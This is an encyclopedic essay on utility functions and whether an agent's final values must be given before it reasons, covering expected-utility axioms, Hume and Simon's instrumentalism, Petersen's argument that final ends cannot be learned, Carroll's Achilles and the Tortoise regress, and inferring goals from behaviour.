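# Utility functions and whether an agent's values must be given before it can reason about them

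## Utility functions, final ends and the claim that reason only serves them

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, and to gambles over them, so that an agent prefers those with higher numbers. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists use utility functions to describe what a person, a firm or a machine wants. These functions are central to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Given an agent's utility function and its beliefs about what each available act would lead to, a decision theorist can work out which act the agent should choose. Decision theorists have much less to say about where the utility function comes from.

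People seem to reason about what to want as well as how to get it. Someone choosing between medicine and music, for example, may not have decided what she wants from a career. But to judge one aim better than another, she seems to need a standard, and a standard for judging aims looks like another aim. If so, some aims have to be in place before the reasoning begins. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about how far this is true, and decision theorists and AI researchers have joined them.

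### Preferences and the numbers that record them

Most philosophers take a preference for A over B to be a judgment that A is more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. Many economists take it to be only a disposition to choose A over B. Either way, if an agent can rank a finite list of options from best to worst, allowing ties, numbers can record the ranking. Any numbers will do if better options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones.

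Decision theorists call utilities of this kind ordinal. They don't measure how much better one option is than another, so averaging them makes no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) demonstrates this with two coin flips. The first is between outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second is between outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second coin flip now ranks higher.

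Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got round this by starting from preferences over gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as though maximising expected utility, a result decision theorists call a representation theorem. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

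The first of the four axioms, completeness, requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if the agent ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then it ranks A at least as high as C. Continuity requires that if the agent ranks B between A and C, there is some gamble between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if two gambles give the same chance of some outcome, that shared part makes no difference to which gamble the agent prefers.

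Suppose an agent ranks three job offers, A above B above C, and is indifferent between taking B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so u(B) = 0.7 because the agent finds B exactly as good. An even gamble between A and C has an expected utility of 0.5, so the agent must prefer B to that gamble, even though this preference was not used to assign the utilities.

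The axioms imply the same preference without any numbers for utility. We can treat each gamble as a draw from a hundred tickets. In the 70% gamble, tickets 1 to 70 yield A and the rest yield C; in the even gamble, only tickets 1 to 50 yield A. The gambles differ only on tickets 51 to 70, where the 70% gamble yields A and the even gamble yields C. By independence, the agent should ignore the tickets on which they agree, so it should prefer the 70% gamble. Since it finds B as good as the 70% gamble, by transitivity it should prefer B to the even gamble.

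The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. If the example had begun with u(A) = 30 and u(C) = 20, B would have received 27 and the even gamble 25, and every comparison would have come out the same. The new numbers are the old ones multiplied by 10, with 20 added, the same kind of conversion that turns Celsius into Fahrenheit. B still lies 70% of the way from C to A. Because the scale has no natural zero or unit, "twice as good" has no meaning on it, and one person's 0.7 cannot be compared with another's. Two people may rank every gamble the same way even though A would delight one of them and be barely tolerable to the other.

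How much the theorem establishes about rational agents depends on how good its axioms are. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* illustrates it with a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, swaps it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the stamp she started with and thirty cents less. Some people object to continuity because they think they would never risk their lives for ten dollars. The standard reply is that they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

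Independence is in more trouble. In the early 1950s the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people violate it and do not seem foolish for doing so. In this version, someone draws one ticket from a hundred:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
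| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and also prefer L3 to L4, because they may get nothing with either. No utility function fits both preferences. If the utility of $0 is zero, preferring L2 requires that 0.34 × u($2,400) be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), while preferring L3 requires that it be less.

### Two readings of the function

In the job example, the agent prefers B to the even gamble, and u(B) is 0.7. There are two ways to understand how these facts are related.

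On one reading, the utility function represents something in the agent that its choices come from, such as the strength of its desires. The agent prefers B to the even gamble because it wants B that much. On the other reading, the function summarises the agent's preferences, including those over gambles. The number 0.7 is then shorthand for some of those preferences, so it cannot explain them. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, calls these readings mentalistic and behaviouristic, and reports that philosophers typically hold the first and economists the second. He thinks the mentalistic reading suits theorists who want to describe how people decide, but that those who want to say how people should decide need the behaviouristic one. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, goes further towards the economists' view, arguing that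 even someone who wants to explain choices in everyday psychological terms should read the preferences in the models as behaviour.

Buchak's handbook chapter *Decision Theory* separates the question of whether preferences define utility or only help an observer discover it from the question of whether utility is psychologically real. This allows a middle position. A functionalist, who identifies a mental state by the part it plays in a person's thought and behaviour, can hold that preferences at least partly define utility and that utility is still real.

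The choice of reading matters most for people who violate the axioms. Suppose someone picks L2 and L3. If her utility function is an input, she may well have one and be failing to maximise its expectation. If it is only a summary of her preferences, she has none, because no function summarises them. Buchak finds a matching ambiguity in the advice to maximise expected utility. It can mean "given your utility function, maximise its expectation", which presupposes that the person already has one. It can also mean "have preferences that some utility function fits", which a person can do by changing what she wants.

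On the summary reading, an agent has preferences, and a theorist who knows enough of them can construct its utility function afterwards. The agent does not need to be given the function before it can reason. This makes the idea that values must come first somewhat less mysterious, but does not refute it. The theorem applies to an agent that already has preferences over a vast range of gambles, and we can still ask whether the agent reached those preferences by reasoning and, if so, from what.

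### Final ends and instrumental values

A final end, also called a final goal, terminal value or ultimate end, is something an agent wants for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value for an agent when it has value only because it helps to bring about something else. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates the difference with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its makers gave it the rules, and after some hours of play it had learned that things tend to go better for the side that keeps its queen. It came to value the queen above the knights, in the broad sense that it processes its inputs in a way that produces behaviour aimed at keeping the queen. Petersen leaves open what more "real" valuing might take. But the queen matters to AlphaZero only because queens help it win, and the program gives up the queen when doing so wins the game.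 Winning is a final end for AlphaZero because it serves no further purpose for the program.

Human examples involve longer chains of reasons. A person wants money for a holiday, wants the holiday in order to relax, and wants to relax in order to feel good. If asked why she wants to feel good, she has little to add. For Petersen, final ends are where these "why" questions stop.

A utility function picks out an agent's final ends only if each outcome contains everything the agent cares about. The outcomes in the Allais table do not meet this condition, because they are sums of money, which nearly everyone values as a means. Leonard Savage, who in 1954 extended the approach to agents who must supply their own probabilities, defined outcomes so that they do meet it. Richard Jeffrey's theory of 1965 does not need such outcomes. In his theory, the desirability of a state of affairs is the average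 of the desirabilities of the different ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities, and each of those ways may be divided further in the same manner. Decision theory as such therefore does not require a bottom layer of final ends, and to say that agents have one is to make a further assumption about them.

### What an agent with a fixed function can revise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, has sketched about the simplest possible model of an agent that does have such a layer. The decision system in his *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* has four parts: a list of possible outcomes, a list of possible actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and a probability function that gives the chance of each outcome under each action. The system computes the expected utility of every action and picks the action with the highest.

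His example is a person whose sister has pneumonia. Her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0. The person can either give her penicillin or withhold it. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so the two actions have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and the person gives her the drug. Suppose the person then comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, and puts her chance of surviving an injection at 0.1. The expected utilities are now 0.1 and 0.3, and the person will fight to keep the drug away from her. The value of penicillin has gone from high to low, but the utilities of her living and dying are still 1 and 0.

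The four parts do not include instrumental values, because in so simple a model each action leads directly to a complete outcome. Instrumental values appear once the agent keeps track of how events lead to other events. If some state B reliably leads to a desired state C, however B came about, the agent can save effort by aiming at B instead of working out the whole future each time. Yudkowsky treats instrumental value as this kind of shortcut, to be dropped wherever the regularity fails. Someone who wants to drive to a shop needs to get into the car, but would not tear off the door with a steam shovel to do so. AlphaZero's sacrifice of its queen, a piece usually worth keeping, is another case.

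When such an agent gets new evidence, it updates its probabilities, and its plans and instrumental values change as a result. It cannot revise its utility function, because every step in the procedure takes the function as given and none produces a new one. This limit comes from how Yudkowsky set up the model. Someone could design a system with a further step that alters the function, but whether such a step could count as reasoning is the point in dispute. The model describes one kind of agent, whose reason only serves its ends, without showing that every agent must be like that.

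People also differ from the model in that they can't simply look up their utility function. In Yudkowsky's example, a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need some thought to see that she values low crime mainly for the sake of human lives and happiness. Her opponent may also want less crime but care about freedom too, either for its own sake or for the sake of something else. Sorting this out is hard, and people get it wrong. A person who succeeds has changed her beliefs about her final ends, but not necessarily the ends themselves. Buchak sees it as an advantage of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that it recovers a utility function from choices between pairs of options, so it applies even to someone who can't find the function by introspection.

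### Hume and Simon on what reason can do

David Hume gave the classic statement of the view that the model illustrates in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He sets out to refute the idea that virtue consists in reason's victory over passion, and concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he means desires and emotions generally, including calm ones such as benevolence, which people easily mistake for reason because they cause so little commotion.

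In one of his two arguments, Hume divides reasoning into two kinds, reasoning about abstract relations, as in mathematics, and reasoning about causes and effects, and claims that neither can move anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes and what he can buy. The arithmetic guides him, but he would have no use for it without that want. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another doesn't move a person who cares about neither. Hume adds that if reason cannot produce an impulse, it cannot resist one either, because only a contrary impulse could do that.

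Hume's other argument is that a passion, unlike a belief, does not represent the world and so cannot be false. An angry or thirsty person is simply in a certain state. Hume infers that a passion can be unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then the fault lies in the belief. Someone who longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious stops longing for it when he finds out that it is not. A passion that involves no false belief cannot be criticised as unreasonable, and Hume accepts that a person may therefore prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without offending against reason.

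Philosophers now call this view instrumentalism. It holds that reason can assess the choice of means to our ends but not the ends themselves. Philosophers dispute whether Hume held it, and *Hume and instrumental reason* presents his arguments as ruling out all practical reason, including instrumental reason. Petersen adapts the reasoning to machines, as an argument that no system could learn its final ends.

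Decision theory looks like Hume's view made exact, with the utility function representing the passions and the probability function representing what reason discovers. The fit is imperfect because expected utility theory, as Buchak notes, constrains desires as well as beliefs. Desires must have enough structure for numbers to represent them. A decision theorist will criticize the stamp collector's circular preferences, and it is not obvious that either of Hume's two grounds for criticism covers her. But like Hume, the decision theorist does not judge the content of preferences, so a person who prefers the end of the world to the scratch can satisfy all four axioms.

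Herbert Simon, who won the 1978 Nobel prize in economics, put the position in modern terms in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). He wrote that reason is "wholly instrumental" and that "at best it can tell us how to get there" (quoted in Smus, *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon*). He also argued, in a passage that Spender (2024) uses as an epigraph in *Simon and Knight*, that reasoning about what to do needs two sorts of premises, values to achieve ("should's") and facts about the world ("is's"). Any attempt to justify these premises by logic only leads back to other values and facts that nobody has argued for either. Spender traces the idea to Simon's undergraduate paper on how Milwaukee's city government divided scarce money between competing aims. Simon came to think that the facts about the city had no bearing on the budget until someone had chosen the values.

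### Three questions about given values

The claim that an agent's values must be given before it can reason about them conflates three questions: whether some values must exist before reasoning starts, whether they must form a complete utility function, and whether anyone can justify them. A person can consistently answer yes to any one of these and no to the other two.

Hume and Simon both think that practical reasoning needs some value to start from. A single desire would be enough, even a vague or weak one, or one that the agent later drops. Because the requirement only concerns where reasoning starts, the values an agent ends up with might bear little resemblance to those it started with.

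Completeness is a much stronger requirement, and Simon did not think that people meet it. He described the full apparatus of expected utility, with its well-defined utility function and its consistent probabilities for all future events, as an "Olympian model" unfit for the human mind. An agent also doesn't need a complete ranking to choose well. Someone who prefers A to each of B, C, D and E can take A without having compared the other four with each other. Many people cannot rank some pairs at all, such as the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. The theorem does not show that such people are irrational, because completeness is one of its assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness, and most decision theorists require only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences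 without breaking the other rules. AlphaZero can have a complete ranking because a game of chess ends in a win, a draw or a loss, whereas a person who cares about her family, her work and the state of the world has far more varied outcomes to compare.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* distinguishes whether a person ought to have an attitude from whether it coheres with her other attitudes. The axioms concern coherence. Someone who prefers the end of the world to a scratch can satisfy them all, so his preferences are coherent, but he may or may not be justified in having them. Simon's regress is meant to show that nobody can justify an end. If it did, it would also show that nobody can justify a belief about the world, which few people accept. Treating ends differently from beliefs requires something like Hume's second argument, that a desire represents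 nothing and so cannot be mistaken. Someone who rejects that argument can accept that all reasoning about ends starts from ends the agent already has, just as all reasoning about facts starts from beliefs already held, and still maintain that some ends are better supported than others.

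## The argument that an agent cannot learn its final ends

Even if reasoning about ends has to start from ends the agent already has, it might lead the agent to replace them. Ebenezer Scrooge, in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, at first cares about money and later about good cheer. Most readers think his basic values changed for the better, which makes the change look like learning. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, sets out a short argument that nobody can learn a final end, and calls it Hume's dilemma.

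### Hume's dilemma

Petersen's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined "paperclip maximiser", a superintelligent machine whose one final end is that there be as many paperclips as possible. The machine also has many instrumental ends, such as mining ore, which it can easily learn by testing them against its final end. It tries mining, checks whether this gets it more paperclips, and continues only if it does.

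Now suppose the machine loses interest in paperclips and starts making staples. If it switched because staples hold paper together better, then it was after something that holds paper together all along, and paperclips were only its first attempt. If it had no such reason, the switch was an accident, and an accident is not a lesson. The argument has three premises:

1. An agent learns only when it changes in the light of some standard of correctness. Any other change is arbitrary.
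2. A standard by which an agent corrects its ends is itself something the agent aims at, and so is a further end.
3. An end that the agent corrects in order to serve a further end was instrumental, not final.

So whenever an agent seems to have learned a new final end, either the old end was not final or the agent did not learn the new one.

It is hard to deny that learning needs a standard. In his later paper, Petersen remarks that if cosmic rays or a dull hammer rearranged his brain, he would not have learned anything, even if he thought better afterwards. To learn, a system must get feedback on how far it is from where it should be, and that feedback presupposes a target. A standard is also needed because a system that could freely adjust both its beliefs and its aims until they matched could always succeed by wanting whatever it already had. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the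 converse of wishful thinking. His example is a person who decides that the grapes out of reach were probably sour and that he never really wanted them. Without a standard, there would be no difference between him and someone who had found out that the grapes were not worth having.

Petersen looks at how agents correct their instrumental ends to show why the standard should be a further end. "Gather the purple berries" directs an animal's movements, but it is also a guess that the berries will keep the animal fed. If the berries make it ill, the guess was wrong. A final end is not a guess about how to get anything else, so no experience can show that it is mistaken. Hume reached a similar conclusion from the claim that passions do not represent the world. Petersen argues from what learning requires, so the argument covers machines as well as people.

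Much of machine learning fits the argument. In reinforcement learning, a program receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Petersen reports Bostrom's view that such a program only gets better at estimating instrumental values, while its reward function, which serves as its final end, stays fixed. This matters to people who want a powerful AI system to share human values, because programmers cannot write those values out in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. The system would therefore have to learn its final ends, but Hume's dilemma seems to show that it can't.

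### Which premise to reject

Petersen rejects the conclusion by attacking the premise that a standard for correcting ends must be a further end. He proposes that an agent can correct its ends by seeking coherence among its beliefs and aims. He calls this standard too formal to count as a goal, though in the later paper he allows that one could call it the agent's true final goal. Others do not dispute the premises. They give the agent a fixed but mysterious end, and the agent learns what that end amounts to. For example, perhaps Scrooge always wanted to be happy but was wrong about how to achieve it.

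The word "arbitrary" is also open to question. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, describes people who "try on" a way of valuing things, as they might entertain a hypothesis to see how the world looks from inside it. He thinks that a person doing this may be creating her values rather than discovering them, and he does not count it as practical reasoning, so he does not support the idea that final ends can be learned. But it would be odd to class what she does with a blow from a hammer. An agent can arrive at a new end through thought, imagination and some sense of what she is rejecting, even if she has not learned it.

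Petersen's second premise, that every standard must be a further end, looks weakest when ends are compared with beliefs. People also need standards to correct their beliefs, including rules of logic, and the mathematician and author Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that these standards cannot all be further beliefs.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, has the two characters discuss a fragment of Euclid's geometry:

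- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise describes two readers who do not yet have to accept Z. One grants that Z follows from A and B but doubts A and B. The other accepts A and B but does not grant that Z follows. The Tortoise then asks Achilles to treat him as the second reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z.

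Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it once Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles says that the Tortoise must now accept Z, because if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if" statement, and that someone might accept A, B and C without seeing that it is true. Achilles writes it down as (D), and the Tortoise grants that too.

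Achilles now thinks he has won. If the Tortoise still refuses to accept Z, he says, "Logic would take you by the throat, and force you to do it!" The Tortoise replies that anything Logic tells him is worth writing down, so Achilles adds (E) to the notebook, which says that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached step one thousand and one, with several million to go.

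The Tortoise accepts every premise but fails to apply modus ponens, the rule that takes a reasoner from "X" and "if X, then Y" to "Y". Achilles gets nowhere because he treats each failure to draw the conclusion as a sign that a premise is missing, when A and B already imply Z without C. If the Tortoise doesn't apply the rule to two premises, he won't apply it to three, even when the third states the rule.

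According to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Abeles and Moktefi, 2017), nobody replied to Carroll's dialogue in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers have since proposed many answers. One is to end the list of premises with a premise that mentions itself, along the lines of "if A, B and this very statement are true, Z must be true". *Bolzano's Tortoise and a loophole for Achilles* (Kappes, 2024) defends a solution of this kind.

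The obvious reply is that the Tortoise could accept even this premise as true without letting it guide what he does. Simchen, in *Rules and Self-Citation*, thinks this reply ultimately fails. He prefers to treat rules as representations of behaviour that people use for various purposes, and argues that on this view Carroll's problem does not arise. But a representation of someone's reasoning is accurate only if the person reasons that way, and the Tortoise does not.

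### Beliefs that do nothing by themselves

In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky (2008) applies the dialogue to minds in general, and then to action. He argues that the Tortoise needs a "dynamic", something that happens in a mind rather than something the mind stores. Here, the dynamic adds Y to the mind's beliefs whenever they already include X and "if X, then Y". A rock lacks this dynamic and cannot acquire it through argument.

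Drawing conclusions is not enough to produce action. Yudkowsky makes up the word "fuzzle" and imagines a mind that believes that if a toddler is on the train tracks, then pulling the toddler off is fuzzle. The mind also believes that there is a toddler on the tracks. Using modus ponens, it will conclude that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle, but it may then do nothing. To act, it needs another process that passes whatever it believes to be fuzzle to the system that controls its movements.

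As with the Tortoise, giving the mind more beliefs does not help. If we teach it that doing fuzzle things is itself fuzzle, it only gains one more belief about what is fuzzle. Proving to it that minds with the missing dynamic are more fuzzle than minds without it would make a difference only if it already tended to replace its own program with any program it believed to be more fuzzle.

A commenter, Ari, objected that the regress starts again, because a mind with a dynamic for acting on fuzzle beliefs seems to need a second dynamic to run the first, and a third to run the second. The reply was that dynamics "don't say things; they do things." A dynamic needs no instruction to run, just as a stone needs none to fall. Ari had treated the dynamic as one more instruction that the mind might or might not follow, which is how Achilles treats modus ponens.

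The example separates a stated value from a disposition to act. A mind can store the sentence "Pulling the toddler off is fuzzle" without acting on it. The sentence affects behaviour only through the disposition, which can also exist without the sentence. Another commenter suggested that the disposition comes first in people, who already do certain things before they have any idea of "fuzzle" and then apply the word to what they find themselves doing.

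The same distinction applies to utility functions. Yudkowsky's model of the person choosing whether to give penicillin had four parts, one of which was a utility function. Computing the expected utilities and picking the action with the highest was something the system did with those parts, not a fifth part. A machine could store a complete and accurate utility function and never act on it, or a fault could make it pick the action with the lowest expected utility every time.

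### Whether the means–end rule is special

The philosopher John Broome describes a man in a burning hotel who intends to live, knows that the open window is his only way out, and sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. He is a practical counterpart of the Tortoise, because he has the end and the belief about the means but does not put them together. Suppose we persuade him to adopt the further end of taking the means to his ends. He still sits there, because the new end cannot move him until he puts it together with a belief about means.

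Peter Railton and James Dreier both take this to show that the rule connecting ends to means has a special status. In *On the Hypothetical and Non-Hypothetical in Reasoning about Belief and Action*, Railton (1997) hopes to find reasons that do not depend on what an agent happens to want in what belief and action essentially involve. He imagines a sceptic asking why she should comply with the norms of practical rationality. On his account, she is asking whether complying would advance her ends, so she is already committed to the means–end rule. She also cannot treat that commitment as an end she might drop at will, because "on pain of regress", Railton writes, "it cannot be just another end of yours".

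Dreier's version of the rule, as Jollimore (2005) reports it in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, is that if you desire something and believe that a certain act will bring it about, you ought to do that act. Normally, we can give a person a reason to act by showing her that the act serves something she wants. This would never work with someone who makes no connection between ends and means, just as offering premises never works with the Tortoise. Dreier infers that a person must accept the rule to be open to reasons at all, and concludes that "the only ultimate sort of reasons are instrumental reasons".

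The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on instrumental rationality raises objections to both. Railton's sceptic can think of the rule as a capacity she exercises on her ends, rather than as one of those ends, and ask why she should exercise it. Having a capacity doesn't settle whether there is reason to use it. Against Dreier, the article observes that a disposition may be indispensable for responding to reasons without determining what the reasons are. In Carroll's original case, the Tortoise does not respond to the evidence for Z, but it would be strange to say that he therefore has no reason to believe Z, since he accepts A and B, with good reason, and they imply it. If so, a person may have a reason to act that her own way of connecting ends and means does not lead her to recognize.

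Brunero (2005) also argues against both accounts and reads the regress more modestly. He holds that being instrumentally rational means having a higher-order commitment to combine willing an end with taking the necessary means. This commitment cannot itself be one of the two things it combines. Similarly, a cook who writes "mix" on a slip of paper and drops it into a bowl of eggs and flour has only added another thing to be mixed. Brunero concludes that the regress does not support instrumentalism.

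Yudkowsky's example strengthens Brunero's case. The fuzzle dynamic is not a means–end rule, since it leads directly from a judgment about an act to the act, regardless of what the agent wants. Yet the same regress appears when someone tries to replace the dynamic with a belief. It would also appear for a rule requiring people to do what they judge to be right, since a person can judge that she ought to get up and still stay in bed. If the regress arises for every rule that takes an agent from one state of mind to another, or to an act, it cannot show that the means–end rule is the only real principle of practical reason.

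Even if the rule has a special status, that might not help Hume's followers. Jean Hampton and Christine Korsgaard, among others, argue that the rule's authority cannot come from any particular desire, because it applies whatever a person desires. Someone who accepts the rule has accepted one command of reason that does not depend on desire, and so has less reason to reject others, such as moral ones. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (1997) goes further and argues that we cannot be required to take the means to our ends unless other principles direct us to adopt certain ends.

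Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, defends Hume by denying that reason commands the means–end rule. He holds that a rule is a genuine command only if a person can disobey it and can reasonably be expected to obey it. A simple version of the rule fails the second condition. A man who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring, but finds that he could only get one by stealing it, should give up the plan, so the rule must at least let him drop the end. Finlay thinks that an acceptable version fails the first condition, because someone who does not take what she believes to be the only means does not really have the end, and so has not broken the rule. On this view, Broome's man does not intend to live, even if he tells himself he does.

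That is a lot to conclude from one lapse. Hubin's account of valuing is easier to accept. It holds that to value something is to be in a state that typically moves a person to act, though it may occasionally fail to. The man on the windowsill can then value his life and still not move. But if something had never been moved by any of its supposed ends, we would have little reason to think it had any.

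### How much has to be in place

Carroll's regress therefore shows that an agent must already have some disposition before it can reason or act on its beliefs. A mind that lacks the habit of drawing conclusions, or of acting on what it believes, cannot acquire it just by being given more premises or beliefs. But this is far from showing that an agent needs a utility function before it can reason.

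A disposition to take means to ends does not contain any ends. Hubin separates the principle that reasons pass from ends to means from the claim that the reasons come from desires, and notes that a person can hold either without the other. Jollimore makes a related point about belief, that formal methods of reasoning need material they cannot supply themselves. An agent needs both this material and a way of reasoning from it. The Tortoise has all the premises he could want and lacks only the way of reasoning. Showing that the material must include an end requires a separate argument, such as Hume's claim that no belief can move anyone without a desire.

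The disposition can also be very limited. The fuzzle dynamic deals with acts one at a time, assigns no numbers, and gives the agent no way to choose between two fuzzle acts when it cannot do both. People apply even modus ponens only some of the time. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gave the example of knowing that *aqua* is Latin for water, seeing the word "aqueduct", and never connecting the two. Reasoners with gaps like this can still begin to reason, and can later notice some of the gaps.

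The regress also does not make any particular disposition permanent. Yudkowsky discusses a mind that replaces its program with one it believes to be more fuzzle, and such a mind could replace even the dynamic that made it act on fuzzle beliefs. The regress requires only that some working disposition carry out the replacement. Brunero (2023), discussing the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum, reports a similar point, that any theory of instrumental rationality takes some attitude as given, such as desire, intention or preference, and uses it to set the standard of success. The theory does not assess that attitude, which leaves open whether something outside the theory could.

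Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that having to start somewhere does not mean starting in the right place. A mind that knows rain makes the street wet might conclude, whenever the street is wet, that it has rained. It would have a good dynamic in Yudkowsky's sense, but it would be wrong whenever the street was wet because someone had washed a car. Similarly, the paperclip maximiser connects ends to means better than any human being, but that does not make its starting point a good one.

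The difference between dispositions and stated values also bears on Hume's dilemma, which assumes that whatever corrects an end must be a further end. Suppose someone tends to give up one of two ends when she finds that they conflict, though she has never wanted consistency or thought about it. Her tendency corrects her ends, but whether it is itself an end depends on how broadly we use the word. If we use it as broadly as Petersen does in allowing that AlphaZero values its queen, her tendency may well amount to valuing consistency, and the dilemma holds. But then the final end she cannot learn may be no more than a habit of resolving conflicts among her other ends, and everything she would list as her values could still change through learning. If an end has to be something she wants for its own sake, her tendency need not be one, and the dilemma's second premise is false.

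## Inferring an unstated utility function from behaviour

Agents often act on values they have never stated. Someone may take the aisle seat on every flight without having a rule about it, so an observer has to infer what she cares about from what she does. Economists have a standard method for this, and AI researchers now apply it to language models, which are programs trained to predict text and then trained further as assistants. Their developers never wrote a utility function into them. If the method works, an agent can have a utility function that nobody gave it and that it does not store anywhere.

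### Revealed preference and the intentional stance

If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, economists say her choice reveals a preference for apples. The term comes from Paul Samuelson, who set out the method in the 1940s. Enough of her choices yield a ranking of the options, and her choices between gambles yield numerical utilities, as in the example of the three job offers. She does not need to know the ranking, but her choices must be consistent. If she bought the apples today and the pears tomorrow at the same prices, no fixed ranking would explain both purchases unless she was indifferent.

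Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that much of machine learning rests on the same idea. In inverse reinforcement learning, for example, a program watches a person act and looks for a reward function under which her actions score well.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" extends this way of thinking beyond shoppers. We take this stance towards a system when we treat it as having beliefs and goals, and predict that it will do whatever serves its goals if its beliefs are true. For example, most people who play against a chess program expect it to move its queen out of danger, though they know nothing about its code. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, thinks the stance is increasingly useful for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. On this approach, a system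 can have a goal that isn't stored separately anywhere inside it, as long as attributing the goal helps us predict what the system will do.

### A function for every behaviour

An observer can find a utility function for any behaviour by giving 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A rock, for example, maximises a function that gives 1 to lying still. The stamp collector who paid thirty cents to get her own stamp back maximises a function that gives 1 to each of her three swaps. By that function she did as well as she could, so the money pump no longer shows that anything is wrong with her.

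Such a function can't be used to predict behaviour, because the observer must know what the agent does before she can write it. So the claim that an agent maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any behaviour. This weakens a common argument about advanced AI. In Levine's version, agents with circular preferences lose money to others, so competition may favour agents that are well described as maximising something. Even if that is right, we learn little about what those agents will do until we know which utility functions are allowed. For example, an agent that cares only about the stamps and money it ends up with will avoid the stamp collector's trades, but one that cares about the trades themselves may keep making them.

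The claim that an agent maximizes utility is more informative when the observer decides in advance what utility may depend on. No utility function of the money won fits the usual choices in Allais's problem, though one that also counted the disappointment of missing a sure $2,400 might. How finely the observer may divide outcomes is itself a philosophical question. In practice, she can look for a function that is much shorter than a list of everything the agent does and that predicts choices she did not use to construct it.

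### Nine left turns out of ten

Even a short description that predicts an agent's behaviour can leave its goal open. Suppose an agent in a maze goes left in nine trials out of ten. It may want to go left and make a mistake 10% of the time, want to go right and make a mistake 90% of the time, or want neither and have a habit of going left nine times in ten. Under all three explanations, each left turn has a probability of 0.9 and each right turn a probability of 0.1, so the observed sequence has a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039. Because the evidence is equally probable under each explanation, it does not favour any of them, and a thousand more trials in the same proportion would not help.

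The formula that AI researchers most often use for imperfect choice has the same gap. It makes the probability of an option proportional to e raised to the power β × u, where u is the option's utility and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. When β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the best option. In the maze, the probability of going left is 0.9 when β times the difference in utility between left and right equals the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The behaviour determines only this product. The difference could be 1 with β at 2.2, or 2 with β at 1.1. It could also be −1 with β at −2.2, which describes an agent that prefers right and reliably picks what it likes less. Researchers usually exclude this last case by not letting β be negative, a restriction that does not come from the data.

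Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an agent's behaviour alone does not determine its goal. They describe an agent as a goal and a "planner", which is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all the agent's errors and biases. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore its goal and produce the behaviour regardless. The observer in their model already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so she would learn nothing more from further experiments.

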